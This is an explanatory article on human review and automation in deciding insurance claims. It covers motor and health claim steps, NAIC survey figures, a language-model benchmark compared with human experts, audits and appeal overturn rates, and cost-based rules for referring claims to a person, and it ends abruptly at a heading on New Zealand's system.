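# Human review and full automation in deciding insurance claims

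## How is an insurance claim decided, and who or what decides it?

An insurance claim is a request for payment under an insurance policy. Claim adjudication means deciding whether the policy covers the claim and how much the insurer owes. Claims examiners, loss adjusters and, in health insurance, nurses and physicians have traditionally done this work by reading forms and files. Insurers now automate parts of it, to widely varying degrees. One program may pay or refuse a claim before any employee has seen it, while another only extracts dates and amounts from a scanned invoice for an examiner.

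Most of the evidence and law on these arrangements concerns health insurance in the United States, but the basic steps are easier to see in a motor claim.

### A motor claim from filing to dispute

Suppose a driver reverses into a concrete post and a garage quotes $2,400 for the repair. The driver files a claim through the insurer's app and attaches photographs and the quote.

The insurer has to establish that the contract was in force on the day of the damage, usually by comparing dates and checking that the car is on the policy. It then has to establish what happened and why. The cause matters because motor policies are divided into separate coverages. *Private Passenger Auto Data Call & Definitions* (2026), published by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' standard-setting body, gives the instructions under which US motor insurers report their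 claims to those regulators. It puts contact with an inanimate object under collision coverage, and theft and other physical damage under a separate coverage. A driver who bought only one of the two may have a valid policy that doesn't cover the damage.

Next, an exclusion may apply. Many personal policies exclude paid delivery work, so if the driver was delivering parcels at the time, the insurer may owe nothing. The claim form may well not mention the parcels. Finally, the insurer works out the amount. If it accepts the quote, it subtracts the deductible, which is the share of each loss that the policyholder agreed to bear. With a $500 deductible, it pays $1,900.

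If the garage had quoted $450, the insurer would have closed the file without paying, and nobody would have disagreed. Under the NAIC instructions, such files count as claims closed without payment, as do those where the insurer investigated and found no policy in force. A count of unpaid claims therefore overstates how often insurers and customers are in dispute. Here, a denial means a decision to refuse a claim or to pay less than the claimant asked. If the insurer values the repair at $2,000 and sends $1,500, that is a partial denial.

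The driver can accept the result, ask for a supplementary payment when the garage finds more damage, complain to the state regulator, or sue. Health insurance has a more formal route. Patients with private coverage can appeal to the plan and then ask for an external review by a body independent of it, as KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) explains. (KFF is a health policy research organization.)

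### What health insurance adds

A motor insurer learns of a loss after it has happened, but a health insurer often decides before treatment whether it will pay. This is called prior authorization. KFF distinguishes it from concurrent review, which takes place while the patient is receiving care, and from claims review, which typically takes place afterwards and settles whether and how much to pay.

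A refusal after treatment leaves somebody with a bill, while a refusal before treatment can mean that the treatment never happens. Insurers defend prior authorization as a check on waste. KLRD's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), a briefing by the Kansas legislature's research staff, cites a federal advisory commission's finding that, in some studies, prior authorization lowered costs without harming quality, for instance by steering patients to less expensive treatments. The briefing also lists delayed care and declining health among the possible effects of prior authorization.

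Health claims also involve two kinds of question, administrative and medical. For a knee scan request, the administrative questions are whether the patient was enrolled on the relevant date, whether the clinic has already billed for the same scan, and whether the plan excludes this type of imaging. The answers are usually in a database or the plan document. The medical question is whether the scan is medically necessary, meaning justified for this patient under the terms of the plan. Answering it requires the medical record and a person or system able to interpret it. The distinction also matters legally, since several states restrict automated denials based on medical necessity but leave administrative denials largely unrestricted.

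### Three kinds of software

The oldest kind of program runs on fixed rules. A person writes a rule such as "if the date of service falls after the end of coverage, refuse", and the program applies it the same way every time, so the reason for any result is the rule. KFF notes that health insurers have long used such decision trees to generate approvals.

To build a statistical model, a developer feeds a program a large file of past claims and their outcomes, and the program finds the patterns that went with each outcome. For a new claim, it produces a score, such as an estimated 97% chance that an examiner would approve it. The insurer chooses a threshold score above which the software approves claims without referring them to a person. If the threshold is 95%, the software approves this claim but sends one scoring 90% to an examiner. If the threshold is 98%, both go to an examiner. The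 program learns from the insurer's past decisions, which may have been wrong. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, a Stanford policy brief by Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), warns that a model trained on an insurer's old denials can treat them as correct and keep repeating them.

Language models, the newest kind, read and write ordinary text. They can find the diagnosis in a physician's letter or condense a two-hundred-page chart into one page. *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, by DeFrain, Andrews and colleagues, collects examples that health insurers gave regulators of software of this general type. The software checks whether a medical record is complete, extracts patient details and matches them to the request, and summarizes clinical notes. Such a model can produce a fluent but false statement, so NAIC's *Artificial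 Intelligence*, a guide for the public, advises careful review when the output feeds an important decision.

Some developers now build language models into agents, which carry out a series of steps and can update records or advance a claim without waiting for an instruction. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a firm that rates insurers' financial strength, told regulators in August 2026 that insurers' agents were mostly in early pilots and low-stakes jobs such as answering common questions. The minutes, NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), also record his view that the usual application in claims is a summary for the adjuster.

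A single claim can pass through several programs. For example, a language model reads a faxed letter, a statistical model scores the request, and a fixed rule compares the score with a threshold and releases the money. Saying that "AI decided" the claim doesn't specify which program did what, or whether any of them could deny it.

### Four ways to divide the decision

In a fully algorithmic process, software both approves and denies claims, and no person looks at a claim before the decision goes out. The clearest example of automatic denial is a case that the US Department of Labor brought against a large third-party administrator, a company that processes claims for employers' health plans. The department alleged that the company automatically denied claims in bulk, without evaluating medical necessity for each one. KFF points out that the allegations did not necessarily involve AI. Software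 that applies fixed rules can also deny claims in bulk. The case ended in a settlement that included a fund to compensate patients for improper denials.

Under approve-only automation, software can approve a claim or refer it to a person, but it cannot deny one. One health insurer told DeFrain and colleagues that its prior authorization model was meant to work this way, and New Zealand's public accident insurer handles injury claims on the same principle. Mello and colleagues argue that the approach suits prior authorization because insurers approve most requests anyway, so automating the clear ones shortens the wait and leaves reviewers more time for the hard ones. Any wrongful denial is therefore a person's decision, though the software can still approve a claim it should not.

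In another arrangement, the machine recommends and a person decides. A respondent in the same survey reported that its pharmacy benefit manager, the contractor that runs its drug coverage, uses machine learning models on every prior authorization request. It said that people are involved at all stages and that a human makes any denial. The NAIC calls this augmentation when the model suggests an answer, and support when it supplies information without suggesting one. The distinction is less clear than it sounds, because a summary that omits the one relevant test result pushes the reader toward an answer without recommending it.

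A person can also decide unaided. For complex medical requests, Mello and colleagues want a professional to read the file itself, without an AI-written summary or a machine recommendation to deny. Some insurers may already work roughly this way. One told the NAIC that practically none of its insurance decisions involved AI. Even then, a rules program will often have checked the patient's enrollment before the file reaches a physician, so only the judgment is unaided.

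Every arrangement except the fully algorithmic one is a human-reviewed process, in which a person with authority to change the decision examines some or all claims before decisions go out. An insurer whose staff read every claim has a human-reviewed process, and so does one whose software approves nine claims in ten and refers the tenth to a person. A company can also use different arrangements for different claims. For example, it can have software approve routine blood tests and have physicians decide claims for spinal surgery.

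### How common automation is

The best figures come from the NAIC, which has surveyed insurers one line of business at a time. The table shows the results for the three most relevant lines.

| Line of insurance | Published | Insurers responding | Using, planning or exploring AI | Using AI in claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | December 2022 | 193 | 88% | 70% |
| Home | August 2023 | 194 | 70% | 54% |
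| Health | May 2025 | 93 | 92% | 33% (in production) |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the motor and home surveys covered only more advanced models, while the health survey also included simpler statistical ones that insurers have used for decades. None of the three surveys was designed to count fixed rules.

For the health survey, 16 states questioned insurers that had more than $250 million in premiums nationwide or a significant share of a local market. The insurers responded between November 2024 and January 2025 (NAIC, 2025). Of the 93 companies, 78 (84%) were already using AI for some purpose. This often-quoted figure is a poor measure of AI use in claims because it includes marketing and fraud detection.

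Mello and colleagues give narrower numbers from the same survey: 37% of insurers using AI for prior authorization and 44% for claims adjudication. These percentages probably include companies that only planned to use AI soon. DeFrain and colleagues count 18 companies with AI in production for prior authorization and 31 for claims adjudication, or 19% and 33% of the 93 companies in the sample. Adding the companies that expected to start within a year brings the totals to 34 and 41, or 37% and 44%. A memo to regulators in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) gives 29% and 62%, which fits the in-production counts if the base is only the companies using or planning AI in the area concerned.

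DeFrain and colleagues found that, of 76 insurers selling individual health policies, 29 used AI to review prior authorization requests for approval and 4 used it to review them for denial. They also asked what share of each company's algorithms ran with no human intervention. Of 84 companies, 54 said none, another 27 said 5% or less, and two said 75%.

Nobody can work out from this survey what share of health claims software decides alone, because the question was about algorithms rather than claims. A low answer doesn't necessarily mean little automation. A company with a hundred models, one of which approves a million claims a year by itself, would truthfully answer 1%. The answers also cover every department and are self-reported. However, the states promised not to use them to judge anyone's compliance with the law, which gave companies less reason to distort them.

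Motor and home insurers use AI for different jobs. *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis* (Gaffney, 2023) reports that 50 motor insurers used models to help determine the settlement amount, compared with two home insurers. One likely reason for the gap is that car parts such as bumpers and doors have list prices, while the damage from a burst pipe varies from house to house. Home insurers mostly used models to sort incoming claims and to spot cases where another party should reimburse the insurer (44 companies each), and a couple were researching models for approving or denying claims.

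Newer figures for these lines are scarce. The NAIC guide, updated in April 2026, still relied on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the motor survey is now four years old. The regulators require motor insurers to report digital, hybrid and non-digital claims separately for 2026, with filings due at the end of April 2027. Europe has more recent figures on generative AI, which includes language models. EIOPA (2026), the European Union's insurance supervisor, found that nearly two-thirds of the 347 insurers that responded, from 25 countries, were using it, although most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. About 64% of the uses they reported were internal, such as tools that extract data from invoices and medical reports.

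### Two ways to be wrong

Human reviewers and automated systems can both make two kinds of error when deciding a claim. They can refuse to pay for something the policy covers (a wrongful denial) or pay for something it does not cover (a wrongful payment).

A wrongful denial harms the claimant first. In motor insurance, the claimant usually has to pay for the repair or drive a damaged car. In health insurance, the harm can be worse. Carroll (2025) cites a KFF survey of patients who had experienced denials, in which 55% paid more than they had expected, 26% had significant delays in treatment, 24% could not get the recommended care and 24% reported a decline in health. Some of those denials were correct, so the figures show the harm a denial can do but not how often denials are mistaken. When the patient cannot pay for care already given, the hospital or doctor may absorb the loss.

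Many wrongful denials are never discovered because no one appeals them. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to the US government's health program for older people, patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of prior authorization denials in 2023. Insurers reversed 81.7% of the appealed denials at least in part, or a little under one in ten of all denials. The appealed cases were probably stronger than average, so the 81.7% overturn rate can't be applied to the denials that no one appealed.

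A wrongful payment costs the insurer money and, over time, raises premiums for its other customers. Most American workers with coverage through their jobs are in health plans that the employer funds and an insurer only runs. In those plans, the employer pays for the insurer's mistake. The person who received the money has no reason to appeal, so the insurer has to look for the error. Two responses to the NAIC's health survey describe exploratory models that pick out claims at risk of overpayment or underpayment for a person to check.

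## How accurate are machines and people at deciding claims?

Little evidence directly compares the accuracy of software and experienced examiners on the same real claims. Mello and colleagues describe concrete evidence on the effectiveness of insurers' AI tools as scarce, and they report that many insurers don't document how accurate their models are. The best substitutes are the audits and appeal records of real insurers, which concern real patients but cover only denials, and a benchmark of invented claims that measures the accuracy of both language models and human experts on every kind of decision.

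### A benchmark of invented claims

Researchers at Fudan and Nanjing universities built *InsClaimBench* (2026), a set of 3,780 claim files in motor, property and health insurance. It tests both the verdict on a claim and the amount to be paid. Earlier benchmarks covered less of this process. InsLogicBench, which Liu and colleagues presented at the ACL computational linguistics conference in 2026, tests only the reasoning from the facts and policy clauses to a verdict.

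The researchers broke policy terms and insurance law into small true-or-false questions, which they call atomic rules, such as whether the event fell within the insurance period or whether an exclusion applies. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote evidence to fit a chosen answer to each rule and combined the pieces into a claim file. Since the intended answers are known, fixed formulas can calculate the correct decision and payment.

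The formulas group the rules into three modules: eligibility (whether the contract and the claimant meet the requirements), event and causation (what happened and why), and coverage and exclusions. A claim is payable only if it passes all three.

In one of the researchers' examples, a medical claim arises during the policy's waiting period, when cover normally hasn't started. The waiting period doesn't bar the claim because the cause was an accident, and the policy makes an exception for accidents. An exclusion also fits the facts, but another exception cancels it. The bill is 24,000 yuan, of which 2,000 is for items outside the policy and 10,000 has already been matched to other compensation, leaving 12,000. The policy reimburses half of the first 10,000 and all of the rest, so the insurer owes 5,000 + 2,000 = 7,000 yuan. An examiner who missed the accident exception would refuse a valid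 claim, while missing the other compensation would lead to a payment of 17,000 yuan.

Six language models each received the complete files as text. In separate requests, each model judged every rule, judged every module, decided whether to pay and, if so, calculated the amount. The amount had to be correct to within one yuan or 0.01%, whichever was larger.

The models made the right decision in 74% to 80% of cases, and got both the decision and the amount right in 48% to 73%. Kimi K2.6 had the best score for decisions but came fifth when the amount also counted. Medical claims were the hardest for every model. Kimi decided 87% of motor claims correctly but only 70% of medical ones.

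Four claims experts worked through a sample of about a tenth of the case families (a family is one claim plus its variants) without seeing the answer key. They got 96.8% of decisions and 96.3% of amounts right. The table compares them with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model with the best score on individual rules.

| Percentage correct | Four experts | GPT-5.6 Sol | Range of the six models |
|---|---|---|---|
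| Individual rules | 94.0 | 95.5 | 87.1–95.5 |
| Cases with every rule right | 92.5 | 36.9 | 14.7–36.9 |
| Eligibility | 93.5 | 92.6 | 78.7–92.6 |
| Event and causation | 97.6 | 73.4 | 70.2–75.6 |
| Coverage and exclusions | 95.1 | 91.7 | 83.6–92.2 |
| Decision to pay or not | 96.8 | 80.1 | 74.2–80.2 |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored nearly as well as the experts on eligibility and a few points lower on coverage. Most of the gap between it and the experts came from the module on working out what happened and why, where every model got its lowest score and the experts got their highest.

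The comparison probably overstates the experts' advantage, though. The experts had the rules and the calculation instructions in front of them, and they judged every rule in a case before deciding it. When a model decided whether to pay, it received the claim file without the text of the rules or its own earlier answers. An insurer building a real system could supply both, and the 17-point gap in decisions could then be much smaller.

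### Why 95% accuracy on each rule is not enough

It may seem strange that a model could answer 95.5% of the rules correctly and still make at least one mistake in most cases. The explanation is mostly multiplication. The benchmark has 86,656 rule judgments in 3,780 cases, or about 23 per case. If each judgment has a 95.48% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all 23 right is

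0.9548²³ ≈ 0.35

The observed figure was 36.9%. A model with independent errors would need about 99.5% accuracy on each rule to get every rule right in nine cases out of ten.

The assumption that errors are independent fits some of the other models poorly. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got 87.1% of rules right, so the same calculation predicts a perfect score in about 4% of cases. The actual figure was 26.5%, because its mistakes were concentrated in some files.

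The experts' mistakes were far more clustered. With 94.0% accuracy per rule, independent errors would have left only 24% of their cases perfect, but the recorded figure was 92.5%. For both numbers to be right, an expert who made any mistake on a case must typically have gotten most of its rules wrong. Perhaps the experts occasionally misread a whole file, but this is an odd pattern for careful reviewers and a reason for some caution about the 92.5%. If the pattern is real, a colleague could catch these mistakes more easily, because a file with most of its answers wrong is easier to spot than one or two mistakes in each of many files.

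### Correct payments with wrong reasons

In about 60% of the cases GPT-5.6 Sol decided correctly, it had misjudged at least one rule. This can happen because a single failed condition makes a claim unpayable. For example, if a driver's policy lapsed a week before a crash, an examiner who checks the dates correctly but misunderstands the cause of the crash will still be right to refuse the claim.

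The rule judgments and the decisions came from separate requests, so a wrong answer on a rule did not necessarily affect the decision. The inconsistency still matters to an insurer, because a claimant whose denial letter gives the wrong reason will waste an appeal arguing against it. An auditor who checks only the payments will miss the fault, which may lead to a wrong payment on a later claim where the dates are in order and the decision depends on the cause.

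To test for this more directly, the researchers changed selected facts in a claim so that the answer to one rule reversed, and left the unrelated evidence alone. They compared 3,405 pairs of original and changed versions. GPT-5.6 Sol judged both versions correctly for 84% of the rules and 68% of the modules whose answers should have changed. When a module's answer should have changed and a model had judged the original correctly, it got the changed version wrong 29% to 40% of the time, depending on which of the six models was tested.

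The models were more likely to miss a relevant change than to change a judgment without reason. GPT-5.6 Sol changed its judgment of a module in 68% of the pairs where it should have, and kept it in 90% of the pairs where nothing relevant had changed. Missing changes is worrying in claims work, where a single unusual fact in an otherwise ordinary file may decide the claim.

Even when a model judged all the changed rules correctly and calculated the original payment correctly, it got the new payment wrong 9% to 19% of the time. Each model also got both payments right in 111 to 147 pairs where a module changed but the payment should have stayed the same. In 27% to 68% of those pairs, the model got at least one of the changed modules wrong.

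### What the benchmark scores mean for real claims

The invented files contain all the evidence and no contradictions, which makes them easier to decide than real ones. GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote the files and was then tested on them. To check whether this mattered, the researchers had another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, write a second set. No model's accuracy changed by more than 1.1 percentage points in any type of insurance, so which model wrote the files seems to have made little difference.

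The benchmark understates what the technology can do in other ways too. Several of the six models are small, fast versions, and stronger models existed by December 2026. The files also contain many exceptions and reversals, while most real requests are routine. In 2018, Medicare Advantage insurers approved 95% of prior authorization requests. A program that approved every request without reading it would have agreed with them 95% of the time, so a single accuracy figure can mean little. The benchmark's accuracy scores also count wrongful denials and wrongful payments equally.

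One test used real records of product warranty claims, which resemble insurance claims. Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, trained a small language model on a company's past claims. Given the customer's complaint and the cause of the fault, the model proposed a repair. In about 80% of the evaluated cases, its proposal was nearly identical to the repair on record, and it did substantially better than general-purpose models without that training. The result suggests that an insurer can gain a lot by training a model on its own files. But the model recommended repairs rather than payments, and the test compared its proposals with the company's past repairs, which may not have been the right ones.

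### How much do people disagree?

A human decision is a good standard only if other competent people would have made the same one. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein made this concern widely known in their book *Noise* (2021). It describes an exercise in which professionals at an insurance company separately put figures on the same cases. The figures differed by several times as much as executives had expected.

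The experts in *InsClaimBench* agreed more closely, but they were answering yes or no, which leaves less room for disagreement than putting a value on a case. They worked in two pairs. The members of each pair judged the same files independently, and they gave the same answer on 91.5% of the rules in one pair and 91.3% in the other. Some of that agreement would have occurred by chance, since any two people who mostly answer "true" will often match. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The pairs scored 0.82 and 0.81. Those are good scores, but the experts still disagreed on about one rule in twelve, even with complete files and explicit rules.

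Agreement was weaker on a less clearly defined task. In *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues, 2026), two clinicians scored how well a language model had extracted facts such as medical complexity and litigation risk from invented claim files. The model averaged at least 4 out of 5 in every category, but the clinicians agreed with each other only moderately. If an insurer checks its software against a single reviewer, the result therefore depends partly on who that reviewer is.

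### The inspector general's audit of real denials

The best evidence on real decisions is *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG). The inspector general's staff randomly sampled denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Billing experts reviewed 430 eligible cases, and physicians also examined 162 of them for medical necessity. A service counted as medically necessary only if a panel of three physicians agreed.

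The reviewers concluded that 13% of the denied prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so the traditional government-run program would probably have approved them. They also found that 18% of the denied payment requests met both Medicare's rules and the insurer's billing rules.

Many of the faulty prior authorization denials came from criteria the insurers had added themselves. One company refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years, and the company allowed only one such device in that period. Medicare's rule on walkers has no such limit, and the physicians found that the patient could not walk safely with a cane alone. Software applying the company's rule would also have refused the walker. Other insurers asked for documents they already had or didn't need, and refused the request when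 nothing arrived.

People and software made much the same mistake in the payment denials. In one case, a reviewer overlooked the prior authorization in a cancer patient's file and refused to pay $336 for radiation treatment. In another, an insurer's computer system failed to recognize the dates an authorization covered, and the insurer refused to pay $668 for radiation treatment.

A programming error affects every similar claim until somebody notices it, whereas a reviewer who overlooks a document affects only one. One insurer's system picked the wrong taxpayer number for a physical therapy provider, so the provider appeared to be outside the insurer's network. The insurer discovered the fault only when the inspector general asked about the case, and said that it might have affected 163 other payment requests. A language model can also make the same kind of mistake repeatedly. GPT-5.6 Sol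 misjudged one InsClaimBench rule, on whether a contractual exclusion covers an expense, in 44% of the relevant property cases. But an insurer can correct a faulty program once for all future claims, which is harder to do with a tired or poorly trained workforce.

AHIP, the insurers' trade association, called the audit report misleading and pointed out that insurers approve 95% of prior authorization requests, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022). The 13% figure comes from just 33 of 247 sampled denials. If insurers deny 5% of requests and 13% of those denials are wrong, they wrongly refuse about seven requests in a thousand. For payment requests, of which they denied 9.5%, the same calculation gives about 17 in a thousand.

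These rates are low, but they apply to very large numbers of requests. If the sampled week was typical, the 15 insurers wrongly refused about 85,000 prior authorization requests and 1.5 million payment requests in a year.

The audit examined no approvals, so it cannot show how often insurers paid for things they should have refused. The inspector general also could not tell whether federal regulators would have allowed some of the denials, because the regulators' guidance on insurers' own criteria was vague. The 2019 error rate may be out of date, because regulators have since tightened the rules. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) explains that, from the 2024 plan year, a Medicare Advantage insurer's prior authorization requirements cannot make its coverage more restrictive than traditional Medicare's.

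### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Audits like this are rare, so public arguments about wrongful denials usually rely on appeals. In the latest figures, from the same KFF analysis, all Medicare Advantage insurers together denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. The appeal and overturn rates were almost the same as in 2023.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has newer but narrower data, covering the largest insurers in 2025. It includes Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, and the marketplace plans that individuals buy under the Affordable Care Act. The figures for marketplace claims after treatment come from KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). Those for care after a hospital stay come from the inspector general,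 as reported in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026).

| Denials | Year | Share appealed | Share of appeals overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage prior authorization, all insurers | 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage prior authorization, largest insurers | 2025 | – | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care prior authorization, largest insurers | 2025 | – | 47% |
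| Marketplace prior authorization, largest insurers | 2025 | – | 43% |
| Marketplace in-network claims after treatment | 2024 | under 1% | 34% |
| Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing facilities | 2024 | 18% | 95% |
| Medicare Advantage, inpatient rehabilitation | 2024 | 31% | 43% |
| Medicare Advantage, long-term care hospitals | 2024 | 36% | 36% |

The drop from 80.7% to 67% doesn't show a trend, because the 2025 figure covers only non-urgent requests at six insurers and KFF weighted it by enrollment.

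Overturn rates depend on more than how often reviewers are wrong. In Medicare Advantage, nearly all appealed denials of nursing facility care are overturned, but fewer than half are for long-term care hospitals. The American Hospital Association (AHA) notes that insurers' overturn rates for inpatient rehabilitation ranged from 14% to 86%, though some companies may be that much worse at the first decision.

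Appealed cases are probably stronger than average, and the insurer may have new information by the time it decides the appeal. An insurer can correctly deny a request that lacks a test result, then correctly approve it once the result arrives. In the statistics, that reversal looks the same as the correction of a mistake.

Insurers have their own reasons to concede appeals. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's star rating, the government's public quality score. If few patients appeal, conceding those appeals may be cheaper than defending them. Medicaid and marketplace plans don't have this automatic review, which may help explain their lower overturn rates. A low overturn rate doesn't prove that the denials were correct either, because the company that made the first decision also decides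 the appeal.

HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* reports that insurers overturned 95% of appealed denials of nursing facility requests. The contractor naviHealth, owned by UnitedHealth Group, handled half of all the requests, and insurers overturned 97% of its appealed denials. The inspector general took the overall rate as a sign that some patients had been refused necessary care. That conclusion is reasonable, but the rate covers only appealed denials, so it doesn't mean that 95% of all denials were wrong. The 90% error rate that plaintiffs allege against nH Predict, naviHealth's prediction software, has the same problem because it also relies on reversed denials.

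The 2019 audit can be used to estimate how much an overturn rate overstates errors among denials that nobody appeals. That year, patients and providers appealed 7.5% of Medicare Advantage prior authorization denials, and insurers reversed a little over 80% of those, or about 6% of all denials. The audit found that 13% of denials were wrong. If every reversal corrected a real error, the remaining wrong denials, about 7% of the total, were among the 92.5% that nobody appealed, which gives that group an error rate of about 8%. If no reversal corrected a real error, all the wrong denials were in that group, and its error rate was about 14%. Both estimates are rough, since the audit covered 15 insurers for one week, but they are far below 80%. Even at 8%, about 290,000 of the 3.6 million denials that went unappealed in 2024 would have been wrong.

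## Which claims can be paid automatically, and which should go to a person?

Human review takes time and money, and for some claims it costs more than the mistakes it would prevent. An insurer can decide which claims to refer to a person by comparing the cost of a review with the loss from a wrongful payment and the harm from a wrongful denial. New Zealand's public accident insurer has published enough about its software to show how such a rule works on real claims.

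### The referral rule

Suppose a program estimates that a claim is payable with probability p. If the insurer pays at once, the payment is wrong with probability 1 − p. If a wrongful payment loses L dollars, the average loss is (1 − p)L. If the insurer denies the claim at once, the denial is wrong with probability p, and if a wrongful denial does D dollars of harm, the average harm is pD. The insurer can also refer the claim to a person, which costs c dollars. For now, assume that the reviewer is always right, so a referral has no other cost. (A request for more information is a further option, with problems of its own.)

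The insurer should pay without review when

(1 − p)L < c, or p > 1 − c/L

and deny without review when

pD < c, or p < c/D

Everything in between should go to a person.

If reviewing a $400 claim costs $20, the threshold for paying it automatically is a score of 1 − 20/400 = 95%. At a score of 97%, paying without review loses 0.03 × $400 = $12 on average, which is less than the review costs. At 90%, the average loss is $40, so the review is worth paying for.

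By the same calculation, the threshold for a $10,000 claim is 99.8%. Automatically paying such a claim at a score of 97% would save the $20 cost of a review but lose $300 on average. An insurer that uses one threshold for claims of every size will therefore check too many small claims or too few large ones.

Now suppose a wrongful denial does $10,000 of harm. Software should deny a claim without human review only if the chance that the claim is payable is below 20/10,000, or 0.2%, so at least 499 of every 500 such denials would have to be right.

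| Loss from wrongful payment | Harm from wrongful denial | Deny at once | Refer | Pay at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $400 | below 5% | 5–95% | above 95% |
| $400 | $10,000 | below 0.2% | 0.2–95% | above 95% |
| $10,000 | $10,000 | below 0.2% | 0.2–99.8% | above 99.8% |

*Probability that the claim is payable, with a review cost of $20.*

L and D can differ from the amount of the claim. L is smaller if the insurer can recover the money later. D can be much larger than the claim. For example, a patient refused a $400 scan may learn of a tumor months late. The claimant bears most of that harm, so an insurer that counts only its own losses will set D too low.

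If a claim is worth only $15, even a payment that is certainly wrong loses less than the $20 cost of a review, so the insurer should pay the claim regardless of its score. An insurer that always did this would probably start to receive many $15 claims, so in practice it needs some lower limit.

Computer scientists call this kind of rule classification with a reject option. "Reject" here means that the program declines to classify a case, not that the insurer refuses the claim. Chow worked out the optimal rule in 1970, according to the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for two possible answers, with the cost of either kind of error set at 1 and the cost of a review at c. The program answers yes if the probability of yes is above 1 − c, answers no if it is below c, and otherwise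 passes the case on. Setting c = 20/400 = 0.05 gives the first row of the table. The cost of a review can also vary from case to case, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). That suits insurance, because a surgeon's file takes longer to read than a garage's quote.

### Fallible reviewers, unreliable scores and scarce staff

Reviewers make mistakes, so a referral costs more than the reviewer's time. If a reviewer refuses a payable claim with probability a, and pays a claim that isn't payable with probability b, the full cost of a referral is

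c + paD + (1 − p)bL

Suppose the reviewer wrongly refuses 1% of payable claims and wrongly pays 10% of the others. For a $400 treatment whose refusal would do $10,000 of harm, the threshold for automatic payment falls from 95% to about 74%. This is because the 1% risk of a wrongful denial adds $100 to the expected cost of referring a payable claim, five times the price of the review. The threshold for automatic denial rises from 0.2% to about 0.6%, so the range of claims that should go to a person shrinks at both ends. Sending a claim to a person can therefore leave the claimant worse off, especially when the software was about to approve it.

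The rule also needs well-calibrated scores, meaning that about 97 of every 100 claims scoring 97% are payable. If only 90 are, paying these $400 claims at once loses an average of $40 each, while the insurer expects to lose only $12. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues showed that the rule does poorly when the estimates are far off, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes of case. An insurer could similarly set one threshold for motor claims and another for medical ones.

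The insurer mainly needs accurate probability estimates near the threshold. If the threshold is 80%, it makes no difference whether a claim's true probability is 88% or 96%, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* notes, because the program accepts the claim either way.

A shortage of staff raises the effective cost of a review. Suppose an insurer's examiners can review 100 claims a day. They should take the 100 claims where a review saves the most. If the least valuable of these reviews saves $60, every extra referral displaces a review worth at least $60, so c is effectively $60 even though the examiner's time costs $20. For a $400 claim, the threshold then falls from 95% to 85%. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) takes this approach for a language model backed by a limited number of experts, with a referral cost that depends on how busy the experts are.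 It also addresses a problem that any insurer will face, which is that the system gets feedback only on the cases that experts review. If nobody checks a sample of the automatic approvals, the insurer can't learn how many were wrong.

Chow's rule refers a case whenever the software is unsure, even if the reviewer would do no better. A newer approach, learning to defer, also takes the human expert's decisions into account. Madras and colleagues introduced it in 2018, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes later versions with a separate cost for each expert and each case. In one experiment in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), researchers sorted human labels for small photographs into three groups, treated each group as an expert, and made each expert knowledgeable about only some kinds of picture. The program learned to send pictures to the more suitable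 experts instead of spreading them evenly.

An insurer could use the same method to assign back-injury claims to one examiner and disputed invoices to another. But to train the system, the insurer would need to know which of each examiner's past decisions were correct, and few insurers are likely to have good records of that.

### Why approve-only automation gives up little

Some facts, such as a policy that ended a year before the accident, can make it almost certain that a claim is not payable. Judgments about medical necessity or the cause of an injury will rarely reach the 99.8% certainty in the example above. It is also hard to verify that the chance of a claim being payable is within the 0.2% limit. At that limit, only two of 1,000 similar past claims would have been payable, so a few mistakes in the records could make the estimate several times too low or too high.

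If software can seldom justify a denial on its own, an insurer loses little by forbidding it to deny claims. The NAIC survey found that far more American health insurers use AI to approve prior authorization requests than to deny them. Word & Brown's *Insurers Vow To Speed Up Prior Authorizations With AI, New Data Standards* (2025) reports that AHIP and the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association told regulators that medical professionals would continue to review any denial an automated system recommends. That commitment is weaker than allowing software only to approve, because the reviewer starts from a machine's recommendation to deny.

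### How New Zealand's system decides

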